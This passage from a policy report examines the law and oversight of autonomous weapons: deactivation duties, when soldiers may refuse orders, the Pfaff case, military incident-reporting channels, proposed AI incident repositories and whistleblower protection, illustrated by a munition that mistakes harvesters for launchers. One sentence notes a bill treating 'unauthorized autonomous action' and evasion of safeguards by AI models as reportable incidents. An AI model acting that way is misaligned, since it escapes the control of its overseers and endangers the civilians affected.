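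The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), an earlier version of the same position paper, treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the crew were already carrying out an attack when the harvesters arrived. The paper argues that users must be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. A weapon that doesn't allow this must have an effective way to destroy or neutralize itself, plus a backup that deactivates it. These features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that allowed a person to intervene, the law may require the attacker to use it.

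Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagrees with the ICRC about timing. Sari argues that nobody can fully assess proportionality until the weapon has picked a particular target, so some legal duties only arise after launch. The people who planned the attack then have three ways to comply:

1. The weapon sends back enough information for people to judge the strike, which slows the attack.
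2. The weapon makes the judgment itself, which current AI cannot do well enough.
3. The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which makes it much less useful.

Sari's third option seems the most realistic for a munition that may lose contact, provided it can detect the risk. This condition is hard to meet because software that misidentifies a harvester as a launcher will not break off the attack to protect it. An automatic abort does not necessarily protect civilians either. The Harpy breaks off if a radar stops emitting, but it would continue towards an active radar beside a crowded hospital.

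The draft that the GGE on LAWS prepared in December 2025 recommended timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. An army could satisfy that wording by fitting only a timer, which limits the danger but does not react to new information. In the rocket-launcher mission, the timer would have ended the search at 14:50, 25 minutes after the harvesters arrived.

It might be better for the munition to end its search after five minutes without a signal from the crew. The link failed at 14:18, so the munition would have dived into the preset patch of empty ground by 14:23, two minutes before the harvesters came. It also would not have destroyed the launcher at 14:31. The enemy could defeat every munition with this setting by jamming it for five minutes, so a commander might reasonably reject the setting over open sea. The case for it is much stronger over farmland at harvest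 time.

### What does US law say about orders?

American military law presumes that an order is lawful. A subordinate who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so "at the subordinate's peril". The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a collection of legal texts for lawyers who advise troops, reproduces these rules.

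The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires troops to refuse an order to violate the law of war if it is clearly illegal or they know it is illegal. Its examples are orders to fire on shipwrecked people and to kill defenceless captives. Subordinates don't have to screen orders for questionable points of law, and the duty to refuse is narrower when they aren't competent to judge whether the order breaks a rule.

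The manual also warns against reading an order as implicit permission to violate the law of war, which supports an operator's decision to abort. The colonel's order to search for launchers was not an order to hit farmers, so an operator who diverted the munition from a harvester would be carrying out the order as intended.

Refusing a lawful order can end a career or lead to prison. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is a dishonourable discharge and five years' confinement, or death in time of war. The maximum for wilfully disobeying a sergeant is a bad-conduct discharge and one year's confinement. In 1995 Specialist Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia that New considered illegal. A court-martial convicted New and imposed a bad-conduct discharge. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld both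 in 2001 and confirmed that the judge, not the panel that serves as a jury, decides whether an order was lawful.

Whether a refusal counts as disobedience also depends on timing. A soldier who is ordered at 13:00 to launch at 14:00 and answers "I won't" has not yet disobeyed. If the order is to launch now, saying "I won't" and making no move to comply is already disobedience. A soldier therefore has time to argue against an order given well in advance, but not against an urgent one.

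Under Army doctrine, soldiers who think an order may be unlawful should seek clarification, and they can ask the person who gave it. If the question is complex, they should get legal advice, and if there is no time for that, they must use their best judgment. When asking for clarification, it helps to state a fact and ask for a decision: "There are five harvesters in the search area and the software confuses them with launchers. Do you still want to launch?" The legal adviser can then help the colonel reconsider.

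Asking also changes what the colonel knows. Before the question, the colonel could honestly say that the photographs showed empty fields, but afterwards it would be much harder to defend launching without further checks. So even if the question doesn't stop the attack, it can put responsibility on the person with the power to do so, especially if someone logs the question.

Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. Obeying one is not an offence in itself, but someone who obeys can still be tried for the crime the order required. Maurer, a former military lawyer, wrote the paper after a public dispute over a video in which six members of Congress urged troops to refuse illegal orders.

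### When is "I was following orders" a defence?

Under Rule 916(d) of the American court-martial rules, acting on orders is a defence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai, Vietnam, in 1968, although he claimed to have acted on orders. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 1973, reasoning that anyone of ordinary sense would have known that killing unresisting villagers was unlawful.

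Article 33 of the Rome Statute has three conditions, and the accused must meet all of them:

- The accused had a legal obligation to obey the order.
- The accused did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful under the article, so in practice the defence applies only to war crimes. This is still more generous than the Nuremberg trials, which, as Human Rights First notes, rejected the defence outright when former Nazis raised it.

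Both tests protect a soldier who obeys an unlawful order through an honest and understandable mistake, but neither protects one who refuses a lawful order by mistake. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an order is unlawful. If the operator obeys and the order was unlawful, the defence will probably apply, because the illegality wasn't obvious. If the operator refuses and the estimate is right, there is a 70 percent chance that a judge will find the order lawful, so obeying is the safer choice for an operator who cares only about avoiding prison.

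### Why does this fit autonomous weapons poorly?

An order to activate a weapon is rarely unlawful on its face. "Search this area for launchers," for example, is an ordinary military order. The operator is more likely to doubt that the software works, or to suspect that the area has changed since it was photographed.

In the rocket-launcher mission, the chance of mistaking at least one of the five harvesters for a launcher was about 10 percent. Suppose the operator suspects that a recent update has raised the error rate from 1 in 50 looks to 1 in 10. The chance would then be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, which is a very good reason to ask the colonel to wait. But no rule sets a percentage at which the attack becomes unlawful. Its lawfulness depends partly on how much the army would gain by destroying the launcher and on whether it could feasibly take more care, so a person of ordinary sense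 could not see that the order was illegal just by looking at it.

The operator may also know more than the colonel about the software but less about the intelligence and the wider battle. The *Law of War Manual* lets subordinates presume that orders are lawful unless they have "specific knowledge to the contrary". A warning that this software version confuses harvesters with launchers might be part of such knowledge. It doesn't establish that the planned attack is illegal, but the operator should pass it on.

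Maurer suggests, from personal experience, that people are less likely to question an order if it concerns a routine task and comes from someone who is high-ranking and whom they trust. All three conditions may hold when a respected colonel orders the sixth launch of the week. The senior and legal reviews give the crew further reasons to trust the order, although neither considered who would be in the field that afternoon.

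Maurer also gives the example of a drone operator ordered to fire at a boat carrying alleged drug traffickers. Most expert commentators considered the American boat strikes of 2025 illegal. But the order comes through the chain of command and relates to a military mission, and nothing in the court-martial manual's description of orders would mark it as unlawful. If the operator can't easily recognize illegality there, a weapon's doubtful error rate is even less likely to justify refusal.

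The defence of superior orders may not come up after a mistaken strike. An operator who honestly expected the munition to hit a launcher has probably committed no war crime, and so needs no defence. The defence is more relevant if someone deliberately orders the operator to target civilians, but such an order is likely to be manifestly unlawful.

Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders, punish those who knowingly or recklessly give them, and make failing to disobey them a form of dereliction of duty. Eugene Fidell, an editor of the Orders Project's collection, argued in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be, given how varied military operations are. For autonomous weapons, Fidell's view seems more accurate. Maurer's definition would cover any order to break the law, but an operator couldn't use it to determine whether launching with a 41 percent chance of hitting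 a harvester would be unlawful. Punishing a failure to disobey could put that operator at risk of prosecution whether they launched or refused. A clear procedure for pausing the launch would probably help more.

### Can anyone call a halt, as on a firing range?

In military training and testing, people can stop firing without first deciding whether an order is lawful. On US Army ranges, anyone who sees an unsafe condition can call a ceasefire, whatever their rank. Air Force crews can end a practice fight by calling "knock it off". At missile test sites, a safety officer can destroy a missile that strays off course. If the brigade had been testing its munition on a range when the harvesters drove in, the most junior soldier present could have called for the test to stop.

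No general rule gives that soldier the same authority in combat, though some narrower procedures exist. In artillery, anyone nearby who sees a danger may call "check firing", which halts the guns at once. When aircraft support ground troops, the controller on the ground can call an abort before a pilot releases a weapon, and a pilot who can't identify the target can decline to release. But these procedures apply only to the people involved in a particular attack, so they wouldn't have given the pilot in the neighbouring battalion authority over the brigade's munition.

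Directive 3000.09 doesn't settle which crew members may switch off a weapon's functions without permission, so a unit has to settle this in its own orders.

Giving more people the authority to stop an attack prevents more mistaken attacks but also more justified ones. Suppose 2 of every 100 attacks are mistaken and the crew can still intervene in every case. Each crew member judges independently, with a 50 percent chance of spotting a mistaken attack and a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping a justified one.

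| People who can call a halt | Mistaken attacks stopped, out of 2 | Proper attacks stopped, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Going from one person to four stops about 0.9 more mistaken attacks, but also about 2.9 more proper ones. If the targets are launchers parked under trees, this is probably worthwhile, since the brigade may get another chance to strike. If they are missiles flying at a ship, blocking almost three more justified shots could get the crew killed. The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because four people looking at the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake.

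A sensible order for the search munition would let any crew member suspend the attack and require the colonel's approval to resume it. A missile defence crew might need to limit the power to suspend to one person. Calls from other units to stop an attack would need authentication, or an enemy could stop attacks by radio. Even an unconfirmed warning about civilians could be grounds for a short pause if the attack is not urgent.

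### Major Pfaff and the right to follow one's conscience

German law gives more weight to conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff was working on SASPF, a software project for the German armed forces. Pfaff believed that the American-led invasion of Iraq was illegal and, as DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* reports, feared that the software would support it. Pfaff refused to continue without a guarantee that it wouldn't.

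The armed forces first treated Pfaff's refusal partly as a medical matter. *HU macht Radio*, from the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group sympathetic to Pfaff, describes a week-long psychiatric examination that found no illness. Superiors then ordered Pfaff, a major, to stop examining whether the work contributed to a crime, and Pfaff refused that order too. In February 2004 a military court demoted Pfaff to captain. Both sides appealed, and the military's attorney asked for Pfaff's dismissal.

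On 21 June 2005, the Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff. Schultz writes in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that the judges relied on the constitutional guarantee that freedom of conscience is inviolable. They required factual evidence that a decision of conscience was serious, deep and absolutely binding on the person who made it, but did not ask whether it was right. The court also expressed "grave concerns" about the legality of the war and of German support for it, such as letting American aircraft use German airspace. Schultz notes that these remarks were not the basis of the judgment. Pfaff therefore did not have to prove that the war was illegal or that the software would be used in it.

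The court's test requires a soldier to show a real crisis of conscience, not merely a political opinion. This makes it difficult for soldiers to use the ruling to avoid any order they dislike, which critics had feared. The defence ministry still tried to limit the ruling's effects. Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007) quotes guidance for military lawyers that aimed to minimise harm to readiness while respecting freedom of conscience. The Deutscher Bundestag (2006), Germany's parliament, published a complaint from opposition members that the guidance reversed the judgment's meaning. According to the passage they quoted, individual soldiers could not have relied on the criminal ban on preparing a war of aggression even if the Iraq war was one.

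German soldiers still face serious penalties for disobedience. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung* (2025) upheld the removal from service of a soldier who repeatedly refused orders to get a COVID-19 vaccination. The constitutional provisions listed with that judgment protect bodily integrity and free speech, not conscience, so it doesn't appear to narrow the same court's Pfaff ruling.

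An American officer in Major Pfaff's position would probably lose. Under the court-martial manual, a service member's conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying a lawful order. *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* (Maurer, 2024) adds that some Army doctrine tells soldiers to reject immoral orders as well as illegal ones, but that only illegality is a legal ground for refusal. The United States recognizes conscientious objectors only if they oppose participation in war in any form, so an officer who accepts artillery but objects to autonomous weapons wouldn't qualify.

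A German officer who refused to train target-recognition software would have a better chance. The officer would have to convince a court that the decision of conscience was binding, but not that the weapon was unlawful. A successful refusal would protect the officer's conscience but not necessarily the people the weapon might hit, because the armed forces could give the work to someone else.

### The case for obedience

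Armies depend on people doing dangerous things they would rather not do. If a battery's crew debates whether to fire at an incoming missile, people may die before they agree. A subordinate may also see only a small part of the situation. An order to leave a village undefended can look senseless to a soldier who doesn't know a larger force is about to be surrounded. Pauline Shanks Kaurin, a military ethicist quoted by Maurer, describes the military's fear that disobedience "produces chaos and unpredictable behavior in stressful situations such as combat".

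A common argument is that an army can have strong discipline and still expect its troops to refuse crimes. Researchers surveyed more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s, after My Lai. Those most committed to the military organization were the most likely to support obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but not clearly illegal ones such as orders to take part in war crimes. This is encouraging, though survey answers may not predict what soldiers do under fire.

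The argument for obedience is convincing when a crew has seconds to stop a missile and no particular reason for doubt. It is much weaker when someone raises a question before a planned launch. In the rocket-launcher mission, the fires officer proposed the attack at 13:00 and the crew launched at 14:00. Anyone who doubted the software had an hour to say so, and a two-minute discussion would have hardly disrupted the brigade's operation.

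Autonomous weapons also make refusal more important in one respect, because fewer people take part in the final attack. A pilot ordered to bomb a military truck may see children beside it and turn away. If a munition makes the same attack out of contact with its crew, nobody can see the children and stop it, so any objection has to come before launch.

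## Where can someone report a legal or safety concern, and what happens next?

An operator who has concerns about a weapon before launch can tell the commander immediately. If the commander dismisses the concern, or the operator notices a problem only after launch, American personnel can report it through at least seven channels.

| Channel | What it is for | Who receives it | What they must do, and by when | Who sees the result |
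|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-of-war report | A possible violation | Chain of command, military police, a military lawyer or an inspector general | Pass it up immediately. There is no fixed date for finishing an investigation | Senior commanders and Pentagon lawyers |
| Mishap report | Accidental death, injury or damage | The unit's safety office and the service's safety centre | Notify at once if serious. An Air Force safety board aims to finish in about 30 days | Commanders and safety staff |
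| Hazard or near-miss report | A danger that has hurt nobody yet | The unit's safety officer | Assess the risk. Deadlines vary by service | The unit, and sometimes the whole service |
| Deficiency report | Equipment that doesn't work as it should | The office that manages the weapon | Investigate the fault. The unit generally has 24 hours to report a critical one | Engineers, the manufacturer and usually the unit |
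| Inspector general complaint | Misconduct, or a concern that others ignored | A service's inspector general or the Pentagon's | Investigate, refer or dismiss. An office that must answer a referral usually has 90 days | The officials responsible. The complainant gets a limited reply |
| Letter to Congress | Almost any lawful concern | A member's office | Nothing, though the services normally answer members' questions | The member and the writer |
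| Civilian harm report | A possible civilian death or injury | The command that ran the operation | Assess whether the harm happened | The command, and Congress in a yearly report |

### Suspected violations of the law of war

The Pentagon's rules for these reports are in Directive 2311.01. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces the directive to 1974, when the department reacted to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam, such as the My Lai massacre. The Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists the version of 2 July 2020, which appears to be the current one.

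A reportable incident is one that a unit commander or other responsible official determines, from credible information, may involve a war crime or another violation of the law of war. Information is credible if a reasonable commander would think it accurate enough to justify further review, so proof is not required first. The rule also covers violations by allies and enemies.

A report normally travels like this:

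1. **A witness tells the chain of command.** Troops, civilian employees and contractors who accompany the force all have a duty to report.
2. **The unit commander decides whether the information is credible.** If it is, the commander immediately reports it through both the operational command and the military department.
3. **Higher headquarters pass it to the combatant commander,** who informs the Pentagon.
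4. **Someone investigates.** A commander can appoint an officer to run an administrative inquiry, and criminal investigators take over if they suspect a serious crime.
5. **Commanders decide what to do about the findings,** such as bringing charges or changing a procedure.

Step 2 is a problem if the unit commander gave the order being reported. A witness can then go to the military police, a military lawyer or an inspector general, who must accept the report and forward it. A unit's legal adviser can also bypass the commander, because Article 6 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice lets military lawyers communicate directly with the lawyers of a higher headquarters.

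The duty to investigate seems to have become weaker. The Department of Defense's *DOD Law of War Manual* (2015), updated in July 2023, cites a policy in the 2006 version of the directive that investigators examine every reportable incident thoroughly. The 2020 version requires an investigation "when warranted". This saves investigators from pursuing flimsy allegations, but it also gives commanders another point at which they can drop a report.

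Reports can also stop at a regional headquarters. A 2024 GAO audit found that Africa Command's reporting policy still used outdated definitions of a reportable incident. As a result, the command might not hear of every alleged violation or be able to forward reports to Pentagon leaders as required.

Suppose the munition in the rocket-launcher mission had killed a farmer driving a harvester. The strike might have been an honest mistake and not a violation. But a neighbouring unit had seen the harvesters and nobody had told the crew, so it would be fair to ask whether the precautions were adequate. A careful colonel would report the strike and let someone outside the brigade answer that question.

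### Accidents, and why safety investigators promise secrecy

The armed forces run a separate system for mishaps, which are unplanned events that injure people or damage property. Under thresholds set in 2019, the most serious class covers mishaps that cause a death, a permanent total disability or at least $2.5 million in damage.

After a serious mishap, a military service may run two investigations. A safety board tries to prevent another accident, while a legal or administrative investigation gathers evidence that commanders and courts can use for discipline, compensation claims and public explanations.

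The safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services treat those statements, along with the board's own deliberations, as privileged. Commanders may use them to prevent accidents but not to punish anyone. Without this protection, a soldier who forgot that a Patriot was in automatic mode would have a strong incentive to keep quiet for fear of a court-martial, and the next crew might then make the same mistake.

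The Supreme Court protected this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot who was injured while ejecting from a plane had sued the companies behind the ejection equipment. The companies used the Freedom of Information Act to request confidential statements that the pilot and the airman who had rigged the parachute had given to safety investigators. The court unanimously let the Air Force withhold the statements.

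The privilege doesn't give anyone immunity. Legal investigators can still interview the same soldier, though they must first warn a suspect of the right to remain silent. They can also use the physical evidence, including logs and video, which normally goes to both investigations. They can't have the soldier's confidential account or the safety board's opinion of what the logs mean.

The privilege disadvantages outsiders. If a board concluded that a manufacturer's software was dangerous, a victim's family might see only the factual record and have to pay their own expert to reach the same conclusion. On balance, though, the privilege seems worth keeping for autonomous weapons, because only the crew can explain what they thought the software was doing, and anyone allowed to investigate can get the machine's record.

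Choosing a channel is harder in combat. Damage the enemy inflicts does not count as a mishap. After friendly fire, the combatant commander must order a legal investigation, and a safety investigation may accompany it. A mistaken strike on a foreign civilian is more likely to lead to a civilian harm assessment than to a safety board, although a software fault may cause any of these three kinds of event.

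### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general first checks whether a complaint falls within the office's authority, then investigates it, refers it elsewhere or closes it. During an investigation, staff interview witnesses, collect records and decide whether the evidence substantiates each allegation. Inspectors general don't suspend the use of weapons or punish people themselves, so staff report their findings to an official who can act on them.

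This channel suits a complaint that someone falsified a test result or ignored three hazard reports. Without help from engineers, few inspectors could work out why a camera confuses harvesters with launchers, so the channel is poorly suited to diagnosing such faults. Referral can also send a complaint back towards the people it concerns. A division's inspector general works for the general commanding that division, so a complaint about that general belongs with the Pentagon's own hotline.

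Reporting anonymously may be getting harder. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers in September 2025 that there would be "no more anonymous complaints". Anonymous complaints are difficult to investigate because nobody can ask the sender follow-up questions. But a complaint from a six-person drone team has few possible sources, and team members may not complain at all if they have to sign their names.

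Service members can also write to any member of Congress. The office usually asks for permission to share personal details, sends a question to the military service, and forwards the answer to the writer. This is a slow way to report a technical fault, and a staffer may know nothing about the weapon. But a member on a defence committee can ask why a programme office did nothing, and can repeat the question in public. The writer has to keep classified details, such as the weapon's target library, out of ordinary letters and emails, but can share them through secure arrangements with staff who have security clearance.

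### Reports of civilian harm

Relatives, journalists, aid groups and the troops involved can all report harm to civilians. Under a Pentagon instruction issued in December 2023, the responsible command assesses whether a US operation more likely than not caused the harm. This is a factual assessment, so the command can find that a strike killed a family without finding that anyone broke the law. Possible violations still have to be considered through the law-of-war channel.

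Congress requires a report by 1 May each year on civilian casualties from American operations. Preparing it requires people with time to compare flight records with reports from the ground, and the Pentagon moved in 2025 to close the central offices that supported this work. A bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would create an office under the Secretary of Defense to coordinate civilian harm assessments and investigations.

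### A weapon that keeps tracking the wrong thing

Suppose the brigade from the rocket-launcher mission gets a version of its munition that lands and flies again if it finds no target. The tested error rate for harvesters is still 1 in 50 looks. After a software update, an operator watching through the camera sees the munition start tracking harvesters 5 times in 60 looks. Each time, the operator aborts the attack before the munition dives.

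At the tested rate, 60 looks should produce about 1.2 mistakes. If the looks are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.7 percent, so the operator has good reason to think something has changed.

Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, so the obvious channels don't fit:

- **The legal adviser** sees no attack on a civilian and no credible sign of a violation. There is no reportable incident.
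- **The mishap system** needs an injury or damage, and there is neither.
- **The civilian harm staff** have no harm to assess.
- **The unit's safety officer** can take a hazard report, but may regard target recognition as a matter for the operations staff. The safety officer may also lack the clearance to see the target library.
- **The programme office** can take a deficiency report. It may reply that the software is known to make this mistake and is working within its specification.

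All five could answer reasonably and the munition would fly again the next morning.

The deficiency report is probably the best fit because it reaches people who can change the software. The operator should mark it as critical, since the fault could kill someone, and copy it to the safety officer as a hazard report. The operator should tell the colonel and the legal adviser first, because neither report automatically stops the next flight, while the colonel can immediately suspend the munition or limit it to places without harvesters.

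Like a question raised before launch, the warning would make a later mistaken strike harder for the colonel to defend. The near miss would not have been a reportable law-of-war matter when it happened, but the legal adviser should keep a copy of the record because it might be the main evidence in a later investigation.

An inspector general is a sensible next step if the colonel and the programme office both ignore the warning. Going to the inspector general first would probably take longer, because the inspector general would have to find out whether the engineers already knew.

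### What should the report contain?

"The munition keeps going after tractors" is not much use to an engineer. A useful report from the operator would include:

- the time, place, weather and light for each mistake
- the versions of the software and of the target library, and the date of the last update
- the target type, area and other limits as the crew loaded them
- the video, with the software's match score for each object
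- every operator input, such as the command to break off, with its time
- any loss of the radio link
- the number of harvesters the software looked at and correctly ignored

People tend to leave out the last item because nothing happened, but without the 55 correct results, nobody can tell whether five mistakes is a lot. The operator's inputs matter too, because if the log shows only that the munition did not attack, an engineer might conclude that the software corrected itself when a person had stopped it five times.

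The crew also needs to save the log quickly. A small munition may overwrite its memory on the next flight, and one that explodes destroys any data it hasn't transmitted. After a serious incident, someone should make a sealed copy of the log and record who has handled it, so that a court can trust it.

The manufacturer may control much of this evidence. The raw log might be in a format that only the company's software can open, or it might be stored on the company's servers. Even with a complete log, investigators may need the model itself to find out why it gave a harvester a high score. The military's rights depend on who paid for the development and what the contract says, and a right to use data is of little use unless the contract also requires the company to hand the data over.

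This gives the company a conflict of interest, since its engineers are often the only people who can interpret a log that might show their own mistake. The engineers should help, but investigators should hold the original data and have someone independent check the analysis. A purchase contract could settle this in advance by requiring readable logs, a fixed storage period and access to the exact software version involved.

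The Senate Armed Services Committee said its draft defence bill would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, instead of leaving the government to argue against them. Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA* reported that negotiators had removed most of the language in an earlier bill that would have helped the Pentagon repair its own equipment. These proposals concern maintenance more than incident logs, but companies could object to sharing either kind of data on the grounds that it would reveal trade secrets.

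Kelly's bill would require, as far as practicable, targeting records that include operator actions and are detailed enough for a review after an engagement. A manufacturer might therefore build a log that starts recording only when the weapon attacks, which would miss cases like the harvester one, where there was no engagement. The requirement would work better if it clearly covered aborted attacks.

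### Did the proposed incident repository survive?

The Senate committee's draft would establish a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "centralized incident reporting repository".

Kelly's bill, one of the draft's sources, gives more detail on what the repository's supporters had in mind. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and MeriTalk reported that the programme was in the bill the committee approved.

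| | Kelly's bill | House committee's programme |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | AI systems of any kind |
| Near misses | Includes wrong target choices that led to no attack | Includes events that could foreseeably have caused significant harm |
| Who can report | Left to the Secretary of Defense | Troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors |
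| What happens next | Analysts look for trends and share lessons | An official sorts reports by the response they need, and can coordinate retesting or limits on use |
| What Congress gets | A classified briefing at least twice a year | An unclassified yearly report from 2027 to 2031, possibly with a classified annex |

Kelly's wording fits the harvester case almost exactly, because it covers weapons that selected targets against the commander's intent "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". The House programme is stronger on what happens after a report. If a fault needed a department-wide response, someone would have to write a plan to correct it and confirm that any fixes were in place before use continued. The official would also have a way to obtain logs and model information promptly. But the programme might not cover a radar-hunting drone that compares signals with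 a fixed library, because such a drone might not count as AI.

Both plans borrow from established safety reporting. The House text emphasizes non-punitive reporting, and Kelly's plan would require the Pentagon to model its practices on aviation where practicable. The best-known American example in aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before analysts use the information. The FAA doesn't receive the names, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

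One reason to collect reports centrally is statistical. Suppose ten crews each see the software mistake harvesters for launchers twice in 40 looks. If the true error rate were 1 in 50, a crew would see two or more mistakes about 19 percent of the time, so no single crew has much reason for alarm. Together, though, the crews have seen 20 mistakes in 400 looks, when 8 would be expected. At that error rate, the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 5,000. Ten safety officers keeping separate spreadsheets would probably miss the pattern.

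A repository can also fail if crews have to fill in a long form for every wrong track, because they may stop reporting or overwhelm analysts with trivial entries. A collection of known weaknesses would be very valuable to an enemy. Kelly's bill requires the Pentagon to follow its classification and security rules, but if those rules are too strict, crews who need a warning won't get it.

There is no public confirmation that the repository survived. The Senate Armed Services Committee didn't mention it when announcing the negotiated bill. Section 217 of the U.S. House text has a "test and evaluation repository", but this is a list of places where the military can test equipment, not a record of incidents. The House text's titles on procurement and on research and testing have no section for an incident repository, but one could still be elsewhere, since the House committee had put its programme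 among the provisions on cyberspace. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) noted that the House and the Senate each released a version on 8 December. Until a bill that includes an incident repository becomes law, crews should assume they have only the existing channels.

A separate U.S. Senate bill instead lists the AI incidents that would require notice, including "unauthorized autonomous action" by a model and attempts to evade safeguards. The list would cover a model that behaves in alarming new ways, but perhaps not one that gets worse at recognizing farm machinery.

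### How do British channels compare?

A British commanding officer who learns that someone under their command may have committed a serious offence, including a war crime, must make sure the service police know. Since 2022, a Defence Serious Crime Unit outside the ordinary chain of command has investigated the most serious cases. Witnesses can also approach the service police directly.

The rule works only if officers follow it. A public inquiry into British special forces in Afghanistan has heard evidence that senior officers suspected unlawful killings in 2011 and did not report their suspicions to the military police. Charles Haddon-Cave, who also wrote the Nimrod review, chairs the inquiry.

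British personnel who believe they have been wronged in their service, for example by a commander who unfairly blocked a promotion, can make a service complaint, normally within three months. They can take some cases to an independent ombudsman. An operator worried about harvesters hasn't been personally wronged, so they would need to file a safety report instead.

Military aviation has the most developed system for such reports. Crews and engineers file occurrence reports, including for near misses, and people who don't want to use their unit's system can report through a confidential scheme. Because these rules apply to aviation, a fault in a drone's target classifier has a clearer reporting route than the same fault in a ground vehicle's. The drone's duty holder must also consider the report.

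Staff in British civil aviation can also report to an outside body, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), a charity that has taken their reports since 1982. CHIRP's staff know who the reporter is, which lets them ask questions, but they remove identifying details before raising the problem with an airline or the regulator. They also publish lessons from the reports.

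A weapons version would have to publish much less. It would need staff with security clearances who worked for neither the unit nor the manufacturer. They could still warn every crew flying the new software that it confuses harvesters with launchers, without revealing which operator had noticed the problem.

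## Are people who object protected from punishment?

An operator who reports that a munition mistakes harvesters for launchers creates work for the colonel, the programme office and the manufacturer. American law forbids commanders to punish service members for such a report, but gives much less protection to those who refuse to launch one. It is also hard to prove that a bad evaluation or a lost posting was a punishment.

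The main law is the Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988, codified at 10 U.S.C. § 1034 as *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions*.

### Which reports does the act protect?

A service member may send a lawful communication on any subject to a member of Congress or an inspector general. Nobody may restrict these communications, so a colonel who told the crew to keep quiet when inspectors visited would break the law even without punishing anyone. The Pentagon inspector general's office (DoD OIG) lists a 2025 report on an alleged restriction at Special Operations Command Pacific.

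Reports to other people are protected only if they go to certain recipients and concern certain subjects. The recipients are the chain of command, the department's auditors, inspectors, investigators and police, a court-martial, and anyone else whom regulations designate. The service member must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these:

- a violation of a law or regulation
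- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"
- a threat by a service member or federal employee to kill or seriously injure people, or to damage property

A reasonable belief is enough, so the operator doesn't have to be right about the software. But the act doesn't specify whether farmers in a foreign country are part of the "public", so a careful operator would also name a rule the brigade may be breaking, such as the duty to keep the weapon within its approved uses.

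The list of protected recipients is poorly suited to reports of weapon faults. A deficiency report goes to the programme office, which is not clearly on the list, and the manufacturer and journalists are not on it. Sending the same facts to the colonel solves this, because the colonel is on the list as part of the chain of command.

The act protects a report even if the service member made it aloud, off duty or for selfish reasons, and even if someone had already disclosed the same facts. It also protects reports made "during the normal course of duties". This second protection matters for autonomous weapons because the people most likely to find a fault are testers and operators whose job is to look for one.

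### How do investigators recognize a reprisal?

A reprisal can be an unfavourable action, such as a poor evaluation, or the loss of a favourable one, such as a promotion. Threatening either is also unlawful. The act specifically includes a significant change of duties that doesn't suit the member's grade, an investigation started mainly to punish the member, and a superior's failure to respond to retaliation they knew about. The action can be fairly small. In a case DoD OIG published in December 2025, an Army Reserve colonel alleged that two officials had ended the colonel's support duties at an Army War College seminar because of communications to members of Congress.

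The inspector general's guidance, not the statute, sets out four questions for investigators:

1. Did the service member make a protected communication, or did someone believe so?
2. Did someone take, threaten or withhold a personnel action?
3. Did the person responsible know or suspect that the member had made the communication?
4. Would that person have done the same without it?

The fourth question usually decides difficult cases. Suppose the operator reports the harvester problem to the colonel on 3 June, and on 20 June the colonel removes the operator from the crew, citing late maintenance records. Investigators would look at the timing, the colonel's motives and how the colonel treated other people with late records. The colonel's explanation would look weak if two other operators were just as late and kept their places, but much stronger if the colonel had proposed the removal in an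 email on 28 May.

For a soldier, investigators have to find that reprisal is more likely than not. For most civilian staff, once the employee shows that a report contributed to the action, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have acted anyway. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that the operator would have lost the place because of the late records alone. A soldier would lose, but a civilian would probably win, because 60 percent is unlikely to count as clear and convincing.

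### Deadlines and remedies

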